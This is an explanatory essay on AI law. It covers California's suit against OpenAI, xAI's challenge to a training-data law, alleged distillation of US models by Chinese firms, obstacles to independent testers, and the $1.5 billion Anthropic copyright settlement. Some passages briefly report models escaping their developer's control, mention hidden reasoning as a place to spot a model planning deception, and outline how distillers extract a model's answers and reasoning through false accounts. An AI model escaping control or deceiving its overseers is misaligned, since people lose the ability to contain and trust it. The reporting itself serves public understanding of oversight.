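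Courts have applied nuisance law to a dispersed danger before. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in California homes. A state appeals court agreed in 2017 that companies that had promoted the paint while knowing of the hazard had created a public nuisance, and they settled in 2019 for $305 million to clean it up. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to apply nuisance law so broadly. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers in 2021, partly because it thought such policy questions belonged to the legislature. OpenAI could make the same argument and add that California's legislature has already passed a law on this subject.

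The fines depend on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the two defendants would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If each misleading statement to a consumer counts as one, the total could be far higher. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson because the company had sent so many misleading communications about pelvic implants. But fines counted by statement would punish OpenAI for what it told the public, and a company could avoid them by promising less.

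### A suit against the whole industry

Four nonprofits went much further than Bonta in the same month by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. They asked for an injunction on the ground that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The plaintiffs include groups that began with separate complaints about technology companies, such as Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online.

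Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the defendants' own warnings. The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's filing that week for its planned share sale, in which the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is an example of Shavell's problem of a company that can cause more harm than it can pay for.

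The nonprofits may have trouble reaching trial. Under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, a requirement that does not apply to an attorney general. A chief executive's forecast is also weak evidence that a particular business practice is unlawful or unfair. If courts do count these warnings against the companies, their executives have a reason to stop giving them.

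### Can a court prevent a catastrophe?

The families' suits mainly offer compensation, though they also prevent some harm when frightened companies change their products. This works reasonably well for harms that recur, because each case improves the product for later users, but badly for a harm so large that no further lawsuits could follow.

California's lawsuit is a better tool for prevention. Bonta wants OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would reduce the danger before release, and he is acting after a break-in that seems to have hurt nobody. If disasters usually follow smaller failures, punishing those failures is a sensible way to avoid disasters. The approach fails when a company hides them.

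California could also use the suit to get information that the investigation did not. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes forward, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath to learn how models escaped and who knew about it. The copyright plaintiffs used the same procedure to learn which books a company had copied.

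The greatest weakness of such a lawsuit is how long it takes. The lead paint case took 19 years, and even a fast case would outlast several generations of models. A judge can issue a preliminary order within months, but only if the state shows that it will probably win. The judge would then have to decide how to contain a model that its makers could not. Courts sometimes appoint a monitor with technical staff to help, but a monitor at OpenAI would have no authority over Anthropic or Google and would leave when the case ended.

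## From 2024: AI companies resist creators' property claims and assert their own

AI companies are usually the defendants in disputes over AI and property, but they also have much of their own to protect, including their models, methods and the make-up of their training data. Since 2024 they have asked governments to limit creators' claims, while relying on property and contract rules themselves against rivals, regulators and, in some cases, safety researchers.

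### Free training as national security

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House, in its proposals for a national AI plan, that applying fair use to AI was "a matter of national security", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek had recently released a model that rivaled American ones at an apparently far lower cost, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the American lead was at risk. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever they could find, so if American companies had to ask permission first, they would have less data and fall behind, making the country less secure.

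Google asked for similar rules the same week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*. The argument also had support outside the industry from the copyright scholar Sag (2025), who told the White House in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that the government must be ready to act if courts rejected fair use for training.

The weak point in the national security argument is the claim that copyright would deprive American companies of data. As Judge Chhabria noted in the Meta case, a company that loses on fair use often needs only to buy a license. Negotiating with millions of authors would be slow and expensive, but Congress could avoid that with a liability rule, which would let companies use the works without permission if they paid a set rate. US law already does this for cover versions of published songs, with a federal board setting the rate. A similar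 rule for AI would give companies the data and authors an income. National security may be a good reason to let companies train on books, but it is a much weaker reason to let them do so without paying.

OpenAI also assumes that an American lead makes people safer. A lead could give a developer time to test a dangerous model thoroughly, but the developer could just as easily use that time to build the next one.

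President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 did not address copyright, although Trump said at its launch that paying for every article a model learns from was "not doable". The Justice Department later went further by supporting OpenAI against the New York Times. This gave developers a powerful ally and reduced authors' bargaining power over licenses.

### xAI's secret recipe

California's AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, similar to the EU's. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns or supplied the data, how much there is, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to models released since 2022. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so the state would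 probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which it is also using against OpenAI.

Elon Musk's xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. A trade secret is information that its owner tries to keep hidden and that is valuable because others don't know it. In the motion's example, most developers might collect court opinions from the courts' own websites, while one finds a less obvious source and builds a better model. If that developer has to name the source, its rivals can use it too.

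The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that this can apply to trade secrets. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so xAI argues that California would be taking its property without paying. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

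CAIDP supports the law, and its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) accuses xAI of claiming other people's copyrighted works and personal data as its own secret. That is a little unfair, because xAI claims the choice and mixture of data rather than the works themselves. But part of the secret's value may be that authors who never agreed to the use of their work don't know whom to sue.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described the industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough to suspend the law while the case continued.

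OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries instead of suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that xAI's claim is much weaker if the state accepts such summaries, since they reveal little. They aren't much use to authors either. OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups, such as public, partner and user data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A novelist can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a particular book.

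The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the state's public disclosure requirement remains in force.

Such laws also face opposition from outside the large companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, fought a separate California bill, AB 412, as a threat to small developers, and Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, welcomed its delay. A developer working alone may find documenting the data harder than building the model, whereas a company like xAI can pay staff to do it.

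### Why safety groups defend a training-data law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology, is defending AB 2013 in court with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the training-data summary the law requires to an ingredient label. A regulator could learn almost nothing from the summary about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but LASST is worried less about AB 2013 itself than about the reasons a court might give for blocking it.

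American judges apply different tests to laws that make people speak. Under the strictest, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and most laws fail. Judge Bernal used an intermediate test, which requires a substantial interest and a rule no broader than necessary. California and LASST want the most lenient test, which generally allows the state to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product if this is not too burdensome. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the strictest test could also lead courts to strike down the disclosure duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Even the intermediate test would give companies better grounds to sue and delay new laws. LASST's lawyer and another supporter of AB 2013 think xAI will probably lose, but if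 it won, the damage could be very large.

The trade-secret argument is less dangerous to safety laws. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve, although a company can also use it to hide embarrassing facts. A safety regulator can still read a secret test result and act on it without publishing it, whereas authors need to see for themselves whose work a company used. Confidential disclosure can therefore meet most of the needs of catastrophic-risk governance, but it gives rightsholders very little.

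The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports the law. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that judges should be more lenient toward laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. If xAI wins, developers with something to hide would gain the most, including those whose secrets have nothing to do with copyright.

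### Training on a competitor's answers

AI companies want protection for their models' answers as well as their data. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When a company has access to the stronger model only as a customer, it usually works like this:

1. The company prepares a large number of questions and tasks in the areas where it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with the model's reasoning if it can get it.
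3. It discards wrong or poor answers.
4. It trains its own model to reproduce the rest.

Developers routinely distill their own models, training smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of larger ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude by sending it more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

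In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, turned the complaint into a security matter. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation itself legitimate but object to the scale and the methods, which include shared premium subscriptions, attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and "transfer stations", gray-market intermediaries that disguise where requests come from.

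The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights under a license that lets anyone build on it. These oddities may be drafting errors and don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to want the evidence behind it.

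The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. Including the purchase price of that data would not change the figure much. At $15 per million tokens, a typical 2025 price for a strong model's output, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, or less than 3 percent of $5.6 million. Any large saving from distillation would have come from sparing DeepSeek research that its American competitors had already paid for.

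### What the law protects

The agencies say the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use. Calling the distillation theft would have been harder, because American law gives developers only patchy rights over their models' output.

| Area of law | What it can protect | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Terms of use can forbid customers to train competing models on the answers | Terms bind only those who accept them, and a court order is hard to enforce in China |
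| Copyright | Code and other material that people wrote | US law requires a human author, so text that a model produces by itself has no copyright |
| Trade secrets | Weights, training methods and reasoning that the developer keeps hidden | An answer sent to any paying customer is not secret, and the law permits reverse engineering |

The developer's most natural claim is for breach of contract, but it would find its loss hard to prove because the customer paid for the tokens. Copyright law can also bar such a claim. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a suit by Musk's social media company X against a firm that collected public posts, ruling that X could not use its terms of service to create a private version of copyright over material that belonged to its users. A Chinese developer could try the same defense, since OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights OpenAI has in its models' answers.

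Deception strengthens a trade-secret claim. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue by analogy that holding ten million conversations through false accounts is not ordinary use, although holding one conversation is.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that long-standing general law, including contract law, can usually handle new technology better than statutes written for it. Distillation is a hard case for that view because contract law, which works well against a customer in California, works badly against a company in Hangzhou that bought access through three intermediaries. This helps explain why the AI companies wanted the government involved.

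### China's reply

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

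The comparison with American practice is only partly fair, because many Chinese models are open and their licenses allow such use. But Chinese entities seem to be working hard to distill closed models too. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation that reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. The report links this to American chip restrictions. One US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

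AI companies defend copying books as a form of learning, but they object when competitors' models learn from theirs. Authors can point out this inconsistency more convincingly than China can. The companies can answer that their competitors agreed to their terms of service and then broke them using false accounts. But Anthropic and Meta took books from pirate libraries, so neither is in a good position to complain about how others get their data. The companies could also cite the Ross ruling, but newspapers can cite it against them.

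Distillation may be the property complaint in the AI debate that matters most for preventing a catastrophe. A company that trains its model on another model's answers may copy the abilities without the safeguards, and several of the accused companies publish their weights. Even if an EU regulator set strict conditions on an American model, similar abilities could still appear in a model that anyone can download for free. The abilities the agencies name are mostly commercial, such as legal work and customer service, though skill at software engineering is also useful for hacking. American developers gain commercially from stopping distillation whether or not the abilities are dangerous.

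### Testing a model without the owner's consent

The same rules can stop people who want to test a model rather than copy it. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist looking for copyright infringement, showed that Midjourney could produce near-copies of film frames. The company banned Southen's account and then new ones. A researcher who checks whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen also has to ask for things the terms of service forbid.

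Developers also hide information that testers need. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage, and warned some who tried to extract it that they could lose access. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for others to train their own models on it, but it also deprives testers of one of the best places to look for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone.

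The three agencies' advice could make this worse. They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An outside tester who sends a model thousands of automated questions may look much like a distiller. If the developer secretly makes the answers less useful, the tester could report that a dangerous model is harmless.

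A researcher may fear a lawsuit even when the company would probably lose. X sued two nonprofits, partly for breach of contract, after they collected posts to study hate speech. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, and appeals judges later seemed doubtful about reviving it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. By then the nonprofits had spent years in court.

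US copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, even if nothing is copied. The government considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another for testing AI models for bias and other harmful output, and the Justice Department supported the request. The Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024. It took the researchers' concerns seriously but found that their difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts and platforms, which an exemption would not change.

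That reasoning is fairly convincing, since a company can close an account without invoking copyright. It also suggests that the remedy lies outside copyright law. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). More than 350 people signed a letter in support. Because a criminal can claim to be a researcher, the proposal would let independent reviewers, such as universities, decide who qualifies. Companies could still refuse to offer these protections, and those with the most to hide have the best reason to refuse. A law could require access for approved testers, as the EU's AI Act does for the European Commission.

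### Guarding the weights

Companies have a much stronger case for keeping model weights secret, because neither the developer's safeguards nor an order to withdraw the model would restrain someone who stole them. A 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, identified 38 ways to attack the security of weights and set out five levels of protection, the highest of which would have to withstand the best-equipped state hackers. The company and the public both want the weights protected, but by Shavell's reasoning the company may spend too little on security, because it would lose only money in a theft, while strangers could lose their lives.

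Trade-secret law offers some protection against theft. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. A conviction may deter other thefts, but it cannot retrieve copies already taken abroad. Safety rules such as the AI Act's requirement to protect the most capable models are better suited to preventing theft, because they apply before it happens.

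A company can keep its model's weights secret, as its property, and still let outsiders find out what the model does. Testers have to ask the model questions and may need to see its hidden reasoning, but they can usually do both on the developer's own computers.

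## 2025 and 2026: who is paid by copyright claims, and whether they slow AI or concentrate it

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, the largest known payment over AI training data. Judge Alsup had ruled that the company could train on books but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the settlement covers that library. Some safety advocates hope that payments of this size will slow the development of dangerous models, while some critics of copyright fear that only the richest developers will be able to afford them.

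### How the $1.5 billion is divided

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case when Alsup retired and approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers 482,460 listed books. By mid-April, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3 percent. The *Anthropic Settlement Update* from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams, reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of the payment for each claimed book.

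| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Fees for the authors' lawyers | −$101,561,111 |
| The lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| $15,000 for each of the three lead plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed book | $3,127 |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then lowered their request to $187.5 million, which was almost seven times the value of their hours at their normal rates. Martínez-Olguín allowed 3.75 times that value. The cut from $187.5 million came to about $195 per book.

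The judge called the payment generous because it is about four times $750, the most common award in copyright cases. Many of the authors who objected compared it with $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement. At that rate Anthropic would have owed $72.4 billion for the listed books, and the settlement is about 2 percent of that.

The maximum was never realistic. Anthropic had raised $13 billion the week it settled and could not have paid $72 billion. The authors might also have lost at trial or on appeal, and courts have doubted whether statutory damages that large are constitutional. But the possibility of a ruinous verdict probably explains why the company paid far more than the price of the books. They cost about $20 each, according to a professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, so one copy of every listed book would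 have cost less than $10 million.

### Publishers, authors and those who got nothing

If a publisher still holds the rights to a book, the publisher and author by default each get half, or about $1,564. For educational books, the split follows the percentages in the contract. Authors who self-published, or whose rights have returned to them, keep the whole amount.

A publisher with many titles on the list collects its half of the payment for each one. Bloomsbury, a British company, has 14,087 titles on the list, and half of the payment for all of them would be about $22 million. In December 2026 Bloomsbury announced a first receipt of £7.2 million, or $9.3 million (EconoTimes, *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*, 2026). *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports a first installment of $2,203.56 per book, so Bloomsbury's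 receipt matches the default half for roughly 8,400 titles. The others may be disputed, unclaimed or under different terms.

Many authors resent the split. One complained on social media that a publisher was taking half of the money for two books after failing to register three others, which lost the author any payment for those. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, is passing its share of about $1.2 million on to the writers.

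Publishers do have a case for taking half of the settlement money. Publishing contracts commonly split any money from copyright suits equally, and more than 170 publishers helped the settlement's administrators find the people owed money. The half left for writers is also a much larger share than their royalty on a new hardcover, which is often 10 to 15 percent of the price. But the publishers' gain depends on old contracts, most of which were written before anyone considered AI training.

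People whose books are not on the list have the strongest complaint. To be listed, a book needed an identification number, and its owner had to have registered it in the United States within five years of publication and normally before Anthropic downloaded it. Authors outside the United States rarely need to register their work at home, so many had never done so. Several Italian publishers, including Longanesi and Garzanti, asked the judge to widen the class, but she refused. People who write only online usually have neither a registration nor an identification number.

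Excluded owners can still sue Anthropic, but without statutory damages an individual suit over the price of one book is not worth a lawyer's time.

### What Anthropic got for its money

In return for the payment, class members gave up their claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied the listed books before August 25, 2025. They can still sue over anything the company has done since then, and over text Claude produces at any time. The Authors Guild welcomes these limits on the release, which let its members bring further claims, in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

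Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them. It does not have to destroy or change any model. One author asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted, and others wanted new licensing schemes or an end to training on scanned books, but the judge held that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic also states that it did not train any model it has sold on any part of the two pirated collections. If so, Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion for building a library of pirated books, not for using them to train commercial models.

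Anthropic presents the case as a victory on the larger question of fair use. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, called Alsup's decision a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law", in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). Her claim overstates one trial judge's authority, but other developers may still act on it.

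Some authors wanted more than the settlement offered. Owners of 1,802 works withdrew from it by the deadline, and the judge allowed two late withdrawals. One was from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and said she had received no notice in Spanish. Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* describes a suit by 100 authors who withdrew. They seek up to $150,000 for each of nearly 500 works, or about $75 million at most, and a court order against further infringement.

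Two law firms have appealed because the judge left them out of the fee award, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. A class member also filed a notice of appeal on August 31, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. The court told the class member to refile it in the proper form. None of this stopped the first payments, which cover about 70 percent of each award and which the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, had scheduled for the week of November 23. Faisal adds that Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19 moved up the deadline for its last deposit, $450 million plus interest, to about December 19.

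### What licenses pay

A settlement pays for past copying, while a license lets a company use the work in the future. The table lists some of the best-known deals. Most have confidential terms, and the sums for News Corp and the New York Times come from press reports.

| Rightsholder | AI company | Announced | Money | What reaches individual creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | No published share for journalists |
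| New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | No published share for journalists |
| HarperCollins | Reportedly Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years | $2,500 to each author who agrees |
| Universal Music | Udio | October 2025 | Not published | Payment for artists who opt in, at unpublished rates |
| Warner Music | Suno | November 2025 | Not published | Artists decide whether users may imitate their voices; rates unpublished |
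| Lionsgate | Runway | September 2024 | Not published | Nothing announced |

The HarperCollins license is the easiest to compare with the settlement. It paid 60 percent more per book and expired after three years, and HarperCollins asked authors for permission first. Writers whose books were listed in the settlement had no choice about the copying, but they did not give Anthropic permission to do anything in future.

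Academic authors have had less say. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024. Many of its authors complained that nobody had asked them, but they had already signed over their copyright or the right to license their work. Newspapers generally own what their staff write, so a reporter has no claim to a license fee unless an employer or a union contract provides one.

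In film, money can also go to the AI company. In December 2025, Disney, one of the most aggressive copyright owners in the world, agreed to make a $1 billion equity investment in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. It collapsed a few months later when OpenAI decided to close Sora.

Licenses mostly go to owners of large, well-known catalogs, because an AI company can license thousands of works in one negotiation. A freelance illustrator with 300 pictures online has little to offer a company that needs millions, and a lawyer would cost more than the license could bring in. Anthropic had disclosed no deals with large catalog owners by the time it settled.

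### The creators' coalition

The Human Artistry Campaign is the broadest American alliance of creators and rightsholders. It started in March 2023 with more than 40 organizations, and its members include the record companies' trade association, the Recording Academy and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The central points of its seven published principles are that AI companies need permission and a license to use copyrighted works, voices and likenesses, and that governments should not create new copyright exceptions for them. The campaign also wants developers to keep records of what they train on.

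In January 2026 it started another campaign, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", supported by hundreds of artists, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett. The slogan describes the harm as an intentional act with a clear victim, which is much simpler to explain than the four fair use factors.

Employers and workers can both support this because they agree that AI companies should have to ask permission, but they disagree about who should be able to give it. A record company that owns a recording can license it for training even if a session musician who played on it objects.

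None of the campaign's principles deals with dangerous abilities, and it has no reason to add one.

### Craig's "copyright trap"

Carys Craig, a law professor at Osgoode Hall, makes the best-known case against this approach in "The AI-Copyright Trap", an article in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*. The trap is believing that copyright is the best tool for protecting human creators from AI. Craig thinks relying on copyright this way would satisfy a few powerful companies, harm the vulnerable people most attracted to it, and be almost impossible to reverse.

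Craig describes three ways people fall into the trap. The first is assuming that if something has value, someone must have a property right in it. AI companies benefit from books, but so do students and later authors, who don't owe a fee for everything they learn. The second is thinking that copying without permission is wrong in itself. Copyright has always allowed some copying, and Craig sees extracting patterns from text as different from the enjoyment of the text that copyright protects. The third is the figure of the starving artist, whom publishers and record companies invoke when they want longer or stronger rights, although they then collect most of the money.

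The settlement supports the third point fairly well. The typical author in the class got one useful payment, Bloomsbury expects millions of dollars, and the writers with the least power mostly got nothing. It supports the first two points less well, because Anthropic's liability came from taking books from pirate sites. A person can believe everyone should be free to learn from books and still think a company should pay for its copies.

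Creators reply that they use copyright because it is the right they have. Most authors and illustrators are freelancers, so antitrust law keeps them from striking as the screenwriters did. The settlement paid individual authors within about two years of the first complaint, while they have received nothing from proposals for a public fund for artists or better unemployment insurance. In the Guild's view, downloading books from pirate sites on an industrial scale now has a "hefty price tag".

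Copyright is the most effective tool freelance creators have now, but it is a poor way to share the gains from AI with everyone who contributed. A levy on AI companies, paid directly to individual creators, would answer much of Craig's objection, but the companies and publishers that dominate the negotiations have little reason to ask for one.

### Do license costs favor large developers?

Other critics worry that requiring licenses would reduce competition between AI companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed California's AB 412, argues that if training requires a license, only companies with a lot of money or their own data will be able to build models. If a complete set of licenses for books, news and music cost $1.5 billion, for example, Anthropic could pay that out of cash and Google could also draw on YouTube, but a company with $50 million could not enter the market.

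The best evidence for this is Ross Intelligence, the legal search company that lost to Thomson Reuters. It closed in early 2021, less than a year after the suit began, because it couldn't raise money while the case was pending. An appeals court decided the fair use question more than five years later. A large company can treat a long lawsuit as an expense, but the same lawsuit can force a small company to close before any judge rules.

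Creators have two good answers. First, a license fee doesn't have to be the same for everyone. A collecting society could charge a percentage of revenue, as music societies often do with radio stations, so a start-up with few customers would pay little. Second, copyright is a small part of what a frontier model costs, and start-ups are already expected to pay for other inputs, such as chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's filing for its share sale, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The settlement is less than 0.2 percent of that.

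Smaller developers also have some legal alternatives to pirated text. In 2025 a group led by the open research organization EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or under an open license. The group trained two small models on it, and they performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size. They were far behind the frontier, but mainly because they were trained with less computing power rather than because they lacked pirated novels.

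Licensing is therefore more likely to concentrate the markets for specialized tools, such as legal search and music generators, than the market for frontier models, which the cost of chips has already concentrated. Exclusive licenses would threaten competition more than expensive ones, because competitors could not get the data at any price.

Concentrating AI development in fewer companies could raise or lower catastrophic risk. A regulator with a few dozen specialists can supervise five frontier developers more easily than fifty. But each of the five would have more money to resist supervision, and a government that depended on them would find it harder to withdraw a model.

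### Whether copyright suits slow dangerous AI

A copyright suit could slow a developer by costing it too much money, by leading a court to ban a model, or by depriving it of data. The settlement is a good test of whether the cost slows a developer, because it is the largest payment so far and the company that paid it publishes its accounts.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
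|---|---|---|
| Money raised the week it settled, September 2025 | $13 billion | 11.5% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 8.9% |
| Money raised in its share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | 1.8% |
| Cash on hand, by Mowshowitz's account | $131 billion | 1.1% |

The settlement was a serious expense for Anthropic in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 it equaled only about eight days' revenue. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company's share sale was the largest in history and that early trading briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. Copyright claims clearly did not deter investors. The company's growth had slowed that summer, but Mowshowitz attributes this to rivals' better models and customers' complaints about Anthropic's own.

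Two of the largest music publishers draw the same conclusion. In August 2026 they sued Anthropic, Dario Amodei and co-founder Benjamin Mann. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) calls the settlement "just the cost of doing business" and too small to deter a company as valuable as Anthropic. The publishers have an interest in saying this because they want a larger award, but the figures support them.

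A court could also order a company to destroy a model. The New York Times asked for this in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, and US copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies. Such an order would slow AI more than any other copyright remedy. But OpenAI would appeal, and could offer to pay for a license in the meantime. By the time the courts had finished, the models named in the complaint would be years out of date, and OpenAI could train their successors on data it had bought.

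No major developer is known to have delayed or withdrawn a general-purpose model because of a copyright suit. Anthropic released several generations of Claude between the authors' complaint in August 2024 and the final approval of the settlement. The clearest effects have been on music generators. Udio stopped letting users download their songs when it settled with Universal, and Suno promised to retire its existing models once licensed models were ready to replace them, but nobody thought either company's models could cause a catastrophe.

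Developers have other sources of data besides the print books that Anthropic turned to in 2024. They increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text that models write, and on math and programming problems that a computer can check. They can also train in countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have broad copyright exceptions for analyzing data, although training there does not protect a company from claims over what its model produces elsewhere. The EU expects developers that sell models in Europe to follow its copyright rules no matter where they trained the models.

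Most plaintiffs also do not own the data behind the most dangerous abilities. A model can learn hacking from open-source code and from practice on simulated networks, and novels and song lyrics contribute very little to that. Scientific papers on pathogens are an exception, because academic publishers own many of them and could refuse to license them for training, which would in principle be a useful veto. But publishers have sold large collections of papers to AI companies with no public sign that they held back dangerous ones, and many papers are free for anyone to use.

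Only a verdict near the $72 billion maximum, while Anthropic was still fairly small, might have stopped a frontier developer. It would have stopped the company with the most pirated books, regardless of how dangerous its models were. Its engineers and customers would probably have gone to competitors, including some that take fewer precautions.

A high enough tax or license fee could conceivably slow the whole industry. If every developer paid 20 percent of its revenue to rightsholders, each would have less money for chips. But investors have funded these companies far beyond their current revenue, and a government that wanted less computing power in use could tax or limit it directly.

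### Whether paid rightsholders stay in the fight

So far, payment has tended to settle a rightsholder's dispute with the company that paid, but not its disputes with other AI companies. News Corp signed its contract with OpenAI in May 2024, and five months later two News Corp businesses sued Perplexity, an AI search company. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon while its lawsuit against OpenAI continued. Sony and Warner Chappell tell the court that they license their songs for some uses of AI, and that AI must develop "on terms that are agreeable to rightsholders".

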